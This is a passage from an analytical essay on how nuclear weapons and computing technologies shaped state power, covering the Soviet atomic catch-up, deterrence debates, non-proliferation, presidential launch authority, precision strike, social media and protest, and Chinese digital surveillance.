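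Their case is strongest on the conflict between inspection and security, which came from the technology rather than from personalities. They acknowledge that their account of Soviet motives relies on thinner evidence, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side. Even though the terms favoured the United States, it is remarkable that the only government with nuclear weapons officially proposed to give them up.

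### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Manhattan Project was huge, but a large country could afford a project that size. Ord calculates that the United States spent about $1.8 billion on the bomb by the end of August 1945, roughly nine days of its total war spending. Two thirds of the project's cost went to building plants. Finding the few thousand scientists needed for the design work was harder than finding the money.

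Ord argues that the most important secret was that a bomb would work. Suppose a project costs 100 and a bomb is worth 300 to a government. If the government sees one chance in four of success, the project's expected value is only 75, so it will probably not start. Once someone else has exploded a bomb, success is close to certain and the expected value rises to nearly 300. The Soviet programme had about 20 scientists in 1943, and Stalin expanded it immediately after Hiroshima.

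Spies supplied many of the details. Soviet scientists first learned from espionage in 1943 that a reactor could produce plutonium for a bomb. In October 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on other parts of the design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

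The American government also published information about the bomb itself. On 12 August 1945 it released the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the bomb was developed, partly to define what its scientists could discuss. Soviet officials printed 30,000 copies in Russian. One sentence in the first edition mentioned that by-products of fission could slow or stop a reactor. Groves had the sentence removed from the next edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two learned from the deletion that the point was important. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the report especially helpful to the Soviet project, while Ord thinks it mostly confirmed what the spies had already sent.

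Even with good information, the Soviet Union still needed uranium, reactors and plants to extract plutonium. Groves thought it lacked good ore, because the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade supply. But low-grade ore is common, and Soviet forces had seized uranium in Germany, which brought their first reactor forward by about a year. The Soviet government opened mines in eastern Europe and used prisoners to build its nuclear plants. By one historian's estimate, the programme cost more in total than the American one.

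British scientists had worked inside the Manhattan Project and knew many of its secrets without having to steal them, but Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964. Industrial effort and political priority seem to have mattered more than access to the design.

American forecasts varied widely.

| Forecaster and date | Expected end of the monopoly |
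|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, science advisers, September 1944 | Other countries could catch up within four years |
| Groves, 1945 | Perhaps twenty years |
| "Pincher" war plan, 1946 | Probably not before 1956 |
| Central Intelligence Agency, September 1949 | Probably mid-1953, and mid-1950 at the earliest |

The intelligence agency issued its forecast three weeks after the Soviet test, when an American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion but analysts had not finished examining it. As late as 1948, Groves was comparing American and Soviet industry to a car and an oxcart. Bush and Conant forecast more accurately because they started from the physics, which every major power knew, and did not assume that the United States could keep control of the raw materials.

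Ord infers from the spying that important ideas in a secret project reach rivals within about two months to two years. He warns that a leading AI developer could therefore have almost no spare time to work on safety. The nuclear case supports his claim about leaks better than his warning about time. Fuchs delivered his description less than three months after Nagasaki, but the Soviet test came almost four years later. A stolen idea shortens a lead to a few months only if the rival can use it without first building a new industry.

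### A thin monopoly or a restrained one

Some people think the monopoly did little harm because it was short and the arsenal was small, which implies that a longer or more complete monopoly would be dangerous whoever held it. Others think it did little harm because a democracy held it and chose not to exploit it, which implies that it matters most who develops such a technology first.

The bombing of Japan is evidence against a simple belief in American restraint. The only use of nuclear weapons in war came during the monopoly, against a country that had none. The United States had built three bombs by early August 1945, and within a month of testing the first it had dropped the other two. About 140,000 people had died in Hiroshima by the end of the year, and about 60% as many died in Nagasaki. The main justification was that an invasion of Japan would have killed even more. But Ord notes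 that some officials also wanted to impress the Soviet Union, and that Byrnes worried about what Congress would say if the $2 billion project had produced nothing.

The small size of the American arsenal largely explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the first years after 1945, but it explains less as the arsenal grew. At the end of 1950, soon after the monopoly ended, the United States had 369 bombs to the Soviet Union's 5, yet it did not attack. This is better evidence of restraint than its inaction in 1946, when an attack would have failed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the Soviet army could still have overrun western Europe, and even five bombs could have destroyed several western European capitals.

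The two explanations also depend on each other, because the number of bombs a president would have considered enough depended on whether he would accept the loss of western Europe. That number might have been as low as 110 if he would, or more than a thousand if he would not. Spies may have saved the Soviet bomb program a year or two. Without that saving, Truman would have faced this choice with several hundred bombs while the Soviet Union still had none.

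## Nuclear weapons after the monopoly, 1949 to 2026

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly but did not give the Soviet Union a reliable way to hit back. For much of the 1950s, a surprise attack by American bombers might have destroyed most of the small Soviet nuclear force on the ground. By the late 1960s, neither country could have attacked the other without losing its own cities.

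### Why survival matters more than numbers

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker's expected loss greater than its expected gain. Suppose a government values a victory at 10 and its own cities at 1,000. It should hold back if it sees more than a 1% chance that the victim will destroy those cities in return. Nuclear retaliation is so damaging that even an uncertain threat of it may be enough to deter an attack.

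The victim can retaliate only with whatever survives the first attack. Strategists call this retaliation a second strike, and its size is

second strike = weapons owned × share that survive × share that reach their targets.

A country with 1,000 missiles at known sites might have 2% of them left after an enemy attack. If 90% of those work, 18 reach their targets. A country with 100 missiles hidden on submarines might have 80% left. At the same reliability, 72 would reach their targets and could do four times the damage.

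Vulnerable weapons also make war more likely. If each side can destroy the other's missiles on the ground, each gains by firing first and knows that its rival does too. The economist Thomas Schelling showed how each side's fear of being attacked could increase the other's until one of them attacked. European generals similarly worried about mobilising too slowly in 1914. A government whose missiles are safe under the sea can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. The United States sent its first missile submarine on patrol in 1960, and the Soviet Union had comparable ones by the end of the decade.

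Each additional warhead also does less damage than the one before. *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), by the former Pentagon officials Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, calculates what one-megaton warheads would do to the Soviet Union. A hundred would destroy 59% of its industry, 400 would destroy 76%, and 1,600 would destroy 77%. Deaths would keep rising, from 37 million with 100 warheads to 116 million with 1,600, but no plausible Soviet aim was worth even the smaller number.

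### Jervis against Lieber and Press

In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that nuclear weapons had fundamentally changed international politics. Once both sides have a secure second strike, he argued, neither can win a war in any useful sense, so great powers should stop fighting each other and have little reason to compete over numbers of weapons. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* summarises the theory as holding that the balance of forces has no meaningful effect on how nuclear-armed states deal with each other.

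But the superpowers did compete. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. The United States aimed many of its own at Soviet missiles and command posts, and its navy tracked Soviet submarines using microphones on the sea floor. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that governments behaved this way because they did not believe a second strike would stay secure. A force that could survive an attack today may be vulnerable to better sensors or more accurate missiles in twenty years.

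Lieber and Press calculated in 2017 that greater accuracy had raised an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened missile silo from about 9% in 1985 to about 80% three decades later. If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 100 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an average of about 83 silos would survive at the old rate (100 × 0.91²) and 4 at the new one (100 × 0.2²). Submarines and mobile launchers are harder to hit because the attacker has to find them first.

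Jervis knew about the arms race and called it illogical. This makes his theory hard to refute, since any competition can be put down to a mistake by the competitors. China's behaviour supports both sides. For decades after its first test it kept a small arsenal, as Jervis would advise. That arsenal has grown from 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, think China's recent deployments seem intended to strengthen its second strike, which would address the worry that Lieber and Press describe.

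Lieber and Press better explain what governments bought, but Jervis better explains why no government has ever tried to disarm a nuclear rival by attacking first. Even an attack that destroyed 96% of 100 silos would leave four missiles, each of which could destroy a city.

### The coercion dispute

In 1960 Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop an opponent from acting, from what he later called compellence, which aims to make an opponent act, for example by withdrawing from a province. *Militarized Compellent Threats*, the article that introduced a dataset of such demands, notes that researchers had studied deterrence far more than compellence. Two articles published together in January 2013 tried to measure whether nuclear weapons help with compellence and crises, and reached different answers.

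*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) argued that a demand works best when the state making it could seize what it wants or punish refusal with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both. A province is hardly worth having after a nuclear attack, and a government that destroyed a city over a minor dispute would face worldwide outrage.

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) starts from brinkmanship, in which two sides raise the risk of war until one gives way. Suppose each side would lose 10 by backing down, while in a nuclear war the first would lose 500 and the second 1,000. The first side can accept up to a 2% risk of war rather than back down, and the second only 1%. A larger arsenal helps if it reduces the damage a country would suffer, for example by destroying enemy missiles before launch. But if the second,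 weaker side cares three times as much about the dispute, it will accept a 3% risk and should win.

| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | More than 200 military demands, 1918–2001 | 52 entries from crises between nuclear states, 1945–2001 |
| Comparison | States with nuclear weapons and states without | The side with more warheads and the side with fewer |
| Success | The target gives in without a major use of force | The state achieves its basic goals |
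| Success rates before adjustments | 20% with, 32% without | 54% with more, 15% with fewer |

These results can both be true. A bomb might be useless for extorting concessions from Vietnam or Serbia, but a larger arsenal might still be useful in a confrontation with Moscow. The measures of success also differ. Kroenig's victories include successful deterrence, because a state that only wants its rival to stay out of a neighbouring country can achieve its basic goal without compelling anyone.

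Kroenig's 52 entries also represent only 26 pairs of opponents, each counted once from either side, and some crises include more than one pair. The United States was the superior side in many of these pairs, so its economy and navy may account for some of its success, though Kroenig tried to adjust for conventional strength. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter from his 2018 book, reports that superior states are over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals, while the unadjusted success rates differ by a factor of three and a half.

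On the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig criticised his opponents for using a new dataset and defended his own source as one that scholars had tested for years. But both datasets leave out disputes that never became public. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, by Downes and Glaser, argues that both camps neglect this selection effect. For example, a nuclear state might have disputes with ten weaker neighbours. Eight quietly give way because they fear it, and two refuse, receive a formal threat and refuse again. A list of threats would show a success rate of zero, although the state got its way in eight of the ten disputes. Downes and Glaser expect states that stay in a crisis to be well matched, which makes the winner hard to predict from their arsenals.

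The Cuban missile crisis shows how much the evidence on nuclear superiority depends on judgement. In October 1962 the United States had roughly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba. Kroenig counts this as an American victory. But President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. He also had overwhelming conventional forces nearby. *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Ruiz and Preble, 2026) argues that by the height of the crisis Kennedy had concluded that nuclear superiority was worthless.

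The war in Ukraine shows the difference between deterrence and compellence more clearly. Russia has hinted at nuclear use repeatedly since its full-scale invasion in 2022. NATO countries have sent weapons but have not sent their armies to fight, and they gave fear of nuclear war as one reason. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, still refused to surrender. One war can't settle a statistical dispute, but the evidence as a whole is much stronger for a deterrent effect than for a general power to extract concessions. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that researchers disagree partly because crises work in different ways, so the average effect depends on which ones they include.

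### Why only nine states have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and sent them to Russia within five years.

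Cost explains part of this. The plants that make material for bombs are expensive and hard to hide. Sweden considered building a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, but its armed forces came to see that it would use up money they needed for aircraft and tanks. Still, a determined government can usually find the money. North Korea and Pakistan built bombs despite being poor, while Germany and Japan have not built any, though they could easily have afforded a programme.

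Many rich countries had less reason to build nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend them. The United States could also threaten to withdraw that protection. In the 1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials warned that buying the plant would endanger South Korea's whole relationship with the United States, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. The Soviet Union used more direct means to keep nuclear weapons out of its eastern European allies' control.

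Although the superpowers were enemies, both wanted few countries to have nuclear weapons. They drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. All other members promise not to acquire one and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they may use nuclear energy, and every member undertakes to "pursue negotiations" on ending the arms race (quoted in European Council on Foreign Relations, *From declaration to feasibility*).

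Moscow and Washington sometimes enforced this policy together. In August 1977 the Soviet government told the Americans that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, and Western governments protested. South Africa abandoned the site but still went on to build bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test.

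The treaty's own effect is hard to measure, because the countries most willing to sign were those with no interest in a bomb. The combination of alliances, inspections and superpower pressure clearly mattered in some cases. Force has also played a part, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

The result is a two-tier order in which five states, also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, may legally keep weapons that nearly everyone else has renounced. India has long called the arrangement discriminatory. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) finds that a growing majority of states want disarmament, while 42 are giving nuclear weapons a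 larger role in their defence. Many of those 42 rely on an ally's weapons.

Nuclear weapons concentrated the ability to destroy, but they gave their owners much less control over other countries than that ability might suggest. Weaker countries kept the independence that Orwell feared they would lose when he predicted a few unconquerable super-states. North Vietnam outlasted the United States, and Afghan rebels outlasted the Soviet Union. In North Korea, the bomb protects a small, poor state from much stronger ones.

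### The long peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after 1945 the "long peace" because no great powers had fought a major war against each other. Supporters of nuclear deterrence often treat this peace as their best evidence. In a 2018 study of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether it could be luck. He found no clear break after 1945, because large wars are so rare and irregular. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

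The answer depends on which wars are meant. If a type of war begins at random, once every m years on average, the chance of seeing none in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 is

chance of no war = e^(−81 ÷ m).

Great powers fought each other about once every twenty years between 1815 and 1945. At that rate, the chance of going 81 years without such a war is less than 2%. Wars on the scale of Napoleon's or the two world wars came perhaps once every fifty years, and at that rate the chance of an 81-year gap is about 20%. The fall in ordinary great-power wars is therefore probably real, but the absence of a third world war is only weak evidence of a change. The first conclusion is also less secure than it looks, because people chose the category of great-power war after noticing the peace, and they have to leave out Korea, where Chinese and American troops fought for almost three years.

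Even if the change is real, it may have other causes. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that two world wars had already taught great powers to avoid a third, and that nuclear weapons were largely irrelevant. Trade, American dominance and the decline of territorial conquest are other possible causes. Mueller's view seems too strong, because historians have good evidence that fear of nuclear war restrained leaders in some crises, including Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But nuclear states do fight limited wars with each other. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains near Kargil in 1999 and exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025.

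A long peace is also weak evidence about the risk that remains. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1949, the world would still have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one (0.99⁷⁷). Few people would accept the same annual risk for another century, over which the chance of avoiding nuclear war would be 37%.

### Presidential launch authority

In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear attack. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase of war plans. The president proves his identity to officers at a command centre by reading out a code from a card, and they send the order to the crews. No law requires Congress or the secretary of defence to agree. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but nobody has tested how they would judge one within a few minutes. About 90 officers, two in each of 45 underground control centres, are on duty at any time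 to launch the 400 land-based missiles, whereas the great powers needed tens of millions of soldiers to wage war in 1944.

This system began as a limit on generals. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission. Missiles later made speed important too, because one fired from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour.

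In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills argued that the bomb changed the American constitution in practice. Most members of Congress knew nothing about the Manhattan Project, and he thinks this secrecy became a model for the presidency. Citizens got used to a leader who had to be ready for war at any moment. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry went further, arguing that nuclear weapons let a president bypass both Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war, and soldiers, who in earlier wars had to consent by fighting.

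The timing fits this argument. Congress last declared war in June 1942. Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking for a vote, and later presidents ordered many smaller attacks on their own authority. In 1973 Congress passed a law, over President Nixon's veto, to limit undeclared wars, but presidents have mostly found ways around it.

But no one used nuclear weapons in those wars. Truman could act quickly in Korea because the United States now kept a large army and bases abroad in peacetime, unlike before 1940. Presidents had also used force without a declaration of war long before the bomb, and Franklin Roosevelt had American warships fighting German submarines in the Atlantic months before Congress declared war in 1941. The Cold War brought the bomb, the standing army and the intelligence agencies together, so we can't tell their effects apart using the American record alone.

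Other democracies offer a partial test. In Britain, the government, not Parliament, had held the power to decide on war for centuries before 1945. Parliament's influence, if anything, grew after 2003. In August 2013, when Britain had been a nuclear power for sixty years, Parliament voted down a proposed attack on Syria by 285 votes to 272. In France, the president gained sole control of nuclear weapons in 1964, but Charles de Gaulle had already strengthened the presidency during the Algerian war.

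Wills and Scarry are therefore right about nuclear war itself, where one person now holds a power that no American president had before 1945. Their wider claim, that the bomb took war powers from legislatures in general, has much weaker support. Sole authority is also more of a choice than it appears. A president responding to incoming missiles has little time to consult anyone, but one considering a first strike could ask Congress. Submarines would survive an attack, so even retaliation could wait until the president had consulted others. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower instead delegated some of his authority, allowing certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him.

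Control of nuclear weapons has not given rulers much power over their own people. In August 1991 Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms confined him to his holiday home in Crimea and took his nuclear briefcase. Their coup failed in three days, partly because soldiers in Moscow would not attack the crowds around the Russian parliament. To stay in power, the plotters needed obedient soldiers and police, as rulers did before 1945. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up that December.

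### Arsenals without a treaty

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were available to armed forces, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantling.

| Country | Warheads available for use, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 |
| United States | about 3,700 |
| China | about 620 |
| Britain | about 225 |
| France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea together | about 800 |

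The American figure is derived from Kristensen and Korda's estimate that Russia and the United States together hold 83% of usable warheads, and the last row is the remainder. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total is still falling only because those two countries are dismantling old warheads. The number available for use has risen for nine years in a row. China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though far fewer warheads.

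New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections had already stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. Donald Trump turned this down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his government called for a new agreement that would include China. The expiry ended the official exchange of data, so outside estimates of both arsenals will become less certain.

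On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that a shared ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers might suit China, because China would be unlikely to exceed it even with every launcher loaded. By December 2026 the three governments had not begun to negotiate any limit.

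## Computers and the internet, 1945 to 2022

The American army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer with about 18,000 vacuum tubes, to calculate artillery tables. But the first problem its operators ran, in December 1945, was a set of equations for the hydrogen bomb. For the next thirty years, governments, universities and large companies owned almost all computers. According to the economist John Tilton, the American government bought every integrated circuit, or chip, that the industry sold in 1962. IBM supplied about 70% of the American computer market.

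By Orwell's rule, such an expensive machine should have strengthened the state. Many Americans feared this in 1966, when officials wanted to combine federal records on citizens in one National Data Center, and the plan failed in Congress. But chips soon became cheap. In 1975 a hobbyist could buy the Altair, a computer kit, for about $400, and by the mid-1980s millions of American households owned a computer.

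Many people now expected the opposite result. In June 1989, days after Chinese troops had killed protesters in Beijing, Ronald Reagan predicted in London that "the David of the microchip" would bring down totalitarianism. In 1996 the activist John Perry Barlow told governments that they had no authority over the internet. Such hopes rested partly on the network's design, which lets data travel around a blocked link. The optimists overlooked that most people reached the network through a few telephone companies, and that every message could leave a record.

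### Why Soviet planning missed the computer

The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into space, yet it fell far behind in computing. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) explains this with an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Planners can run standardised operations, but they lack the scattered, local knowledge that matters when nobody knows what a technology will be good for. Zelenograd, the Soviet microelectronics city near Moscow, worked to central orders, while an engineer in Silicon Valley whose employer rejected an idea could take it to someone else.

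Suppose ten designs each have a 10% chance of success. A planner who picks one has a 10% chance of finding a winner. Ten investors whose different opinions lead each to back a different design have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one. They also spend ten times as much, which wastes money if everyone already knows the best design, as they usually did in steel.

Frey also credits American antitrust policy. IBM began to sell software separately from its machines in 1969, under threat of a lawsuit, and the government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984. Both steps opened markets to new companies. He finds a milder version of the Soviet problem in Japan and western Europe, where close coordination between governments, banks and large firms had helped countries catch up but worked less well once computers made it uncertain what to do next.

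The Soviet case has other explanations too. Western countries restricted exports of advanced computers, and in the late 1960s the Soviet government chose to copy IBM's machines, which kept its industry a step behind. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters blames rivalry between ministries for the failure of a planned national computer network. On his account, the system suffered from too little central control as well as too much. The American government did not leave chips to the market in the early years either, though it bought them from competing firms.

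China later built a huge internet industry under one-party rule by letting private companies compete, so the Soviet failure is better evidence about central planning than about dictatorship.

### Precision strike

Soviet officers did see what computers could do in war. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, warned that accurate conventional weapons linked to good sensors were becoming almost as destructive as nuclear ones. The reason is that accuracy saves bombs very quickly. Military planners measure it by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the bombs land. If misses scatter randomly around the target, a 90% chance of at least one hit requires

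bombs needed = 3.3 × (CEP ÷ target radius)².

Bombing accuracy is measured by circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the bombs are expected to land. At a CEP of 1,000 metres, typical of high-altitude bombing in the Second World War, an air force needs about 33,000 bombs for a 90 per cent chance of hitting a target with a radius of 10 metres at least once. It needs about 330 at a CEP of 100 metres and four at 10 metres. American aircraft flew hundreds of missions against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam from 1965, but did not bring it down until May 1972, when they used laser-guided bombs.

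The new weapons had their first large trial after Iraq invaded Kuwait. From 17 January 1991, an American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks, then defeated them on the ground in a hundred hours. Of about 795,000 coalition soldiers, roughly 240 died in the fighting, fewer than one in 3,000. Guided weapons made up about 8% of what coalition aircraft dropped, but they did much of the damage to bridges, bunkers and command posts.

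Many American officers and analysts concluded that a revolution in military affairs had begun. They believed that an army that could see the whole battlefield, share that information over a network and hit whatever it saw would no longer need large numbers of soldiers.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle replied in 1996 that technology alone could not explain the result. American marines fought with tanks designed decades earlier and lost very few people, while thousands of Iraqi armoured vehicles survived the bombing. At the battle of 73 Easting, one American troop with nine tanks destroyed more than two dozen Iraqi tanks in about 23 minutes and lost nobody. The Iraqis had posted too few lookouts and had piled sand around their tanks, which revealed the tanks' positions to American gunners but did not stop shells. In Biddle's computer simulation of the battle, American losses rose sharply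 when the Iraqis avoided these mistakes, even though American equipment stayed the same.

Biddle concluded that skill and technology multiply each other's effects. Better weapons make mistakes far more dangerous, but a defender who disperses, hides and digs in properly can still survive those weapons. His evidence has limits, because a simulation depends on its programmers' assumptions and weeks of bombing had probably made the Iraqis fight worse than they otherwise would have. Still, his account fits a later battle better. In March 2002 American forces attacked al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley in Afghanistan. They had watched the small battlefield with every sensor they had, but he found that they had located fewer than half of the enemy positions before their soldiers ran into them.

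The American army took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, when about two thirds of the bombs and missiles its aircraft used were guided. By the end of 2011, almost 4,500 American soldiers had died in Iraq, many from homemade roadside bombs. In Afghanistan, the Taliban recaptured Kabul in August 2021, after twenty years of war. A guided bomb can hit any building whose coordinates the crew enters, but the crew can't learn from it who is inside. On 13 February 1991, two guided bombs hit their intended target in Baghdad, which turned out to be a shelter with more than 400 civilians in it.

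Precision weapons thus widened the gap between the United States and other conventional armies, but they did not give the United States much more control over hostile populations. The gap later began to close. By 2020 Azerbaijan could destroy Armenian tanks with armed drones bought from Turkey, a task that only a few air forces could have carried out in 1991.

### Phones, protests and trust in government

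In 2010 the political scientist Larry Diamond named the hopeful view of the internet "liberation technology". Within months, protesters who organised partly on Facebook and Twitter had helped to overthrow rulers in Tunisia and Egypt. But people in cities are more likely both to own phones and to protest, so a simple correlation between the two is weak evidence that phones cause protest. Three groups of economists looked for better tests.

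In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) studied how basic mobile phones, which could call and text but hardly use the internet, affected protest in Africa between 1998 and 2012. They compared small areas within the same country. Lightning damages phone equipment, so networks spread more slowly in stormy places, and they used lightning frequency as an instrumental variable for coverage. According to their summary of the same name in Microeconomic Insights, phones made no difference to protest in good economic times. When growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none.

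Lightning could affect protest in other ways, for example through harvests, but it did not predict protests in the years before phones arrived. Journalists may also hear about more of the protests in places with phones, but this is less likely to explain the result because surveys that asked people directly whether they had protested gave similar results. The surveys also suggest that better information and easier coordination each account for about half of the effect.

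The second study, *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020), examined how the social network VK affected protests in 625 Russian cities after the fraudulent election of December 2011. Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006 and first opened it to fellow students at St Petersburg State University. Their friends at home joined early, so VK grew faster in the home towns of students who attended at the same time as Durov than in those of slightly older or younger students. Using this accidental difference, the study found that 10% more VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%.

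The *Online Corrigendum* (2023) reported that 58 cities in the original data had the wrong coordinates, which had distorted the figures for distance to Moscow and St Petersburg. With the correct coordinates, the students' home towns no longer predicted VK use. The F-statistic in this table measures how well the home towns predict VK use, and values below about 10 suggest that the prediction is too weak to rely on.

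| Version | F-statistic | Effect of 10% more VK users on the chance of a protest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.0 | 4.6 points |
| Correct straight-line distances | 0.7 | 20.6 points, but any value is possible |
| Driving distances | 14.4 | 4.3 points (range 1.6 to 11.6) |
| Simple comparison, no student data | – | 0.5 points |

Enikolopov and colleagues prefer driving distances because, they argue, the two straight-line distances are so closely correlated (0.98) that using both makes the calculation unreliable. Their argument is reasonable, and cities that sent more students in Durov's years had more protests in every version of the analysis. But they chose driving distances after the original method had failed, and the resulting estimate is eight times as large as the one from the simple comparison. We can therefore be much more certain that VK helped people to protest than about how much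 it helped.

The social network VK seems to have increased protest in Russia by helping people who were already angry find each other. It did not do so by turning people against the government, since cities with more VK users gave the ruling party and its candidates slightly more votes, if anything. Protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, although news of the election fraud spread widely on both.

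The third study, *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021), matched the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for browsing and video, to surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries. The share of people living within reach of 3G rose from 4% in 2007 to 69% in 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is how the internet influences government policy* (2019). In an average region, 39% of the population gained access over the decade, which lowered the share of people with confidence in their national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021) compares the effect on approval to that of a 2.2-percentage-point rise in unemployment.

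3G mobile internet lowered approval of the government only where the government did not censor the internet, and lowered it most where the government did censor newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, about a tenth of the total, 3G raised approval. Guriev and colleagues infer that people were learning the truth about their governments. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change.

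As 3G spread in Europe, governing parties lost 4.7 percentage points of the vote in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. This suggests that voters were not only learning about corruption, since that should have helped any honest opposition party.

All three studies measure protest or opinion, which are not the same as power. By 2022 none of the four Arab countries whose rulers fell in 2011 and 2012 was a stable democracy. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that online organising lets a movement fill a square before it has leaders who can negotiate or members who will stay. The German unions and parties of 1918 had spent decades building up such leaders and members.

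### Surveillance in China

Governments learned as well. Enikolopov and colleagues note that the Russian protests of 2011 surprised the authorities, and warn that a prepared government can censor or manipulate the same networks. China prepared more thoroughly than any other country. By 2022 it had hundreds of millions of cameras and also collected data on payments and phone locations, according to Axios' *Beijing is creating a digital surveillance-based governance model* (2022).

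Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, offers a theory of how a dictator can use such data. Suppose 20 people in a town of 1,000 would organise a revolt, and the ruler doesn't know which ones. He can prevent the revolt by providing better schools and clinics, at a cost of 1 per resident, or 1,000 in all. If surveillance identifies the 20, he can instead arrest them at a cost of 10 each, or 200. If the surveillance itself costs less than 800, he saves money by making the arrests, and the other 980 residents lose the better schools and clinics. A ruler who can do this has less reason to share power in the way Acemoglu and Robinson described.

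Xu tested the theory by comparing Chinese counties before and after they installed digital surveillance systems. After installation, the counties spent more on police, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. Officials might have installed the systems because they expected trouble, which would also explain the arrests but would less easily explain the cut in public goods.

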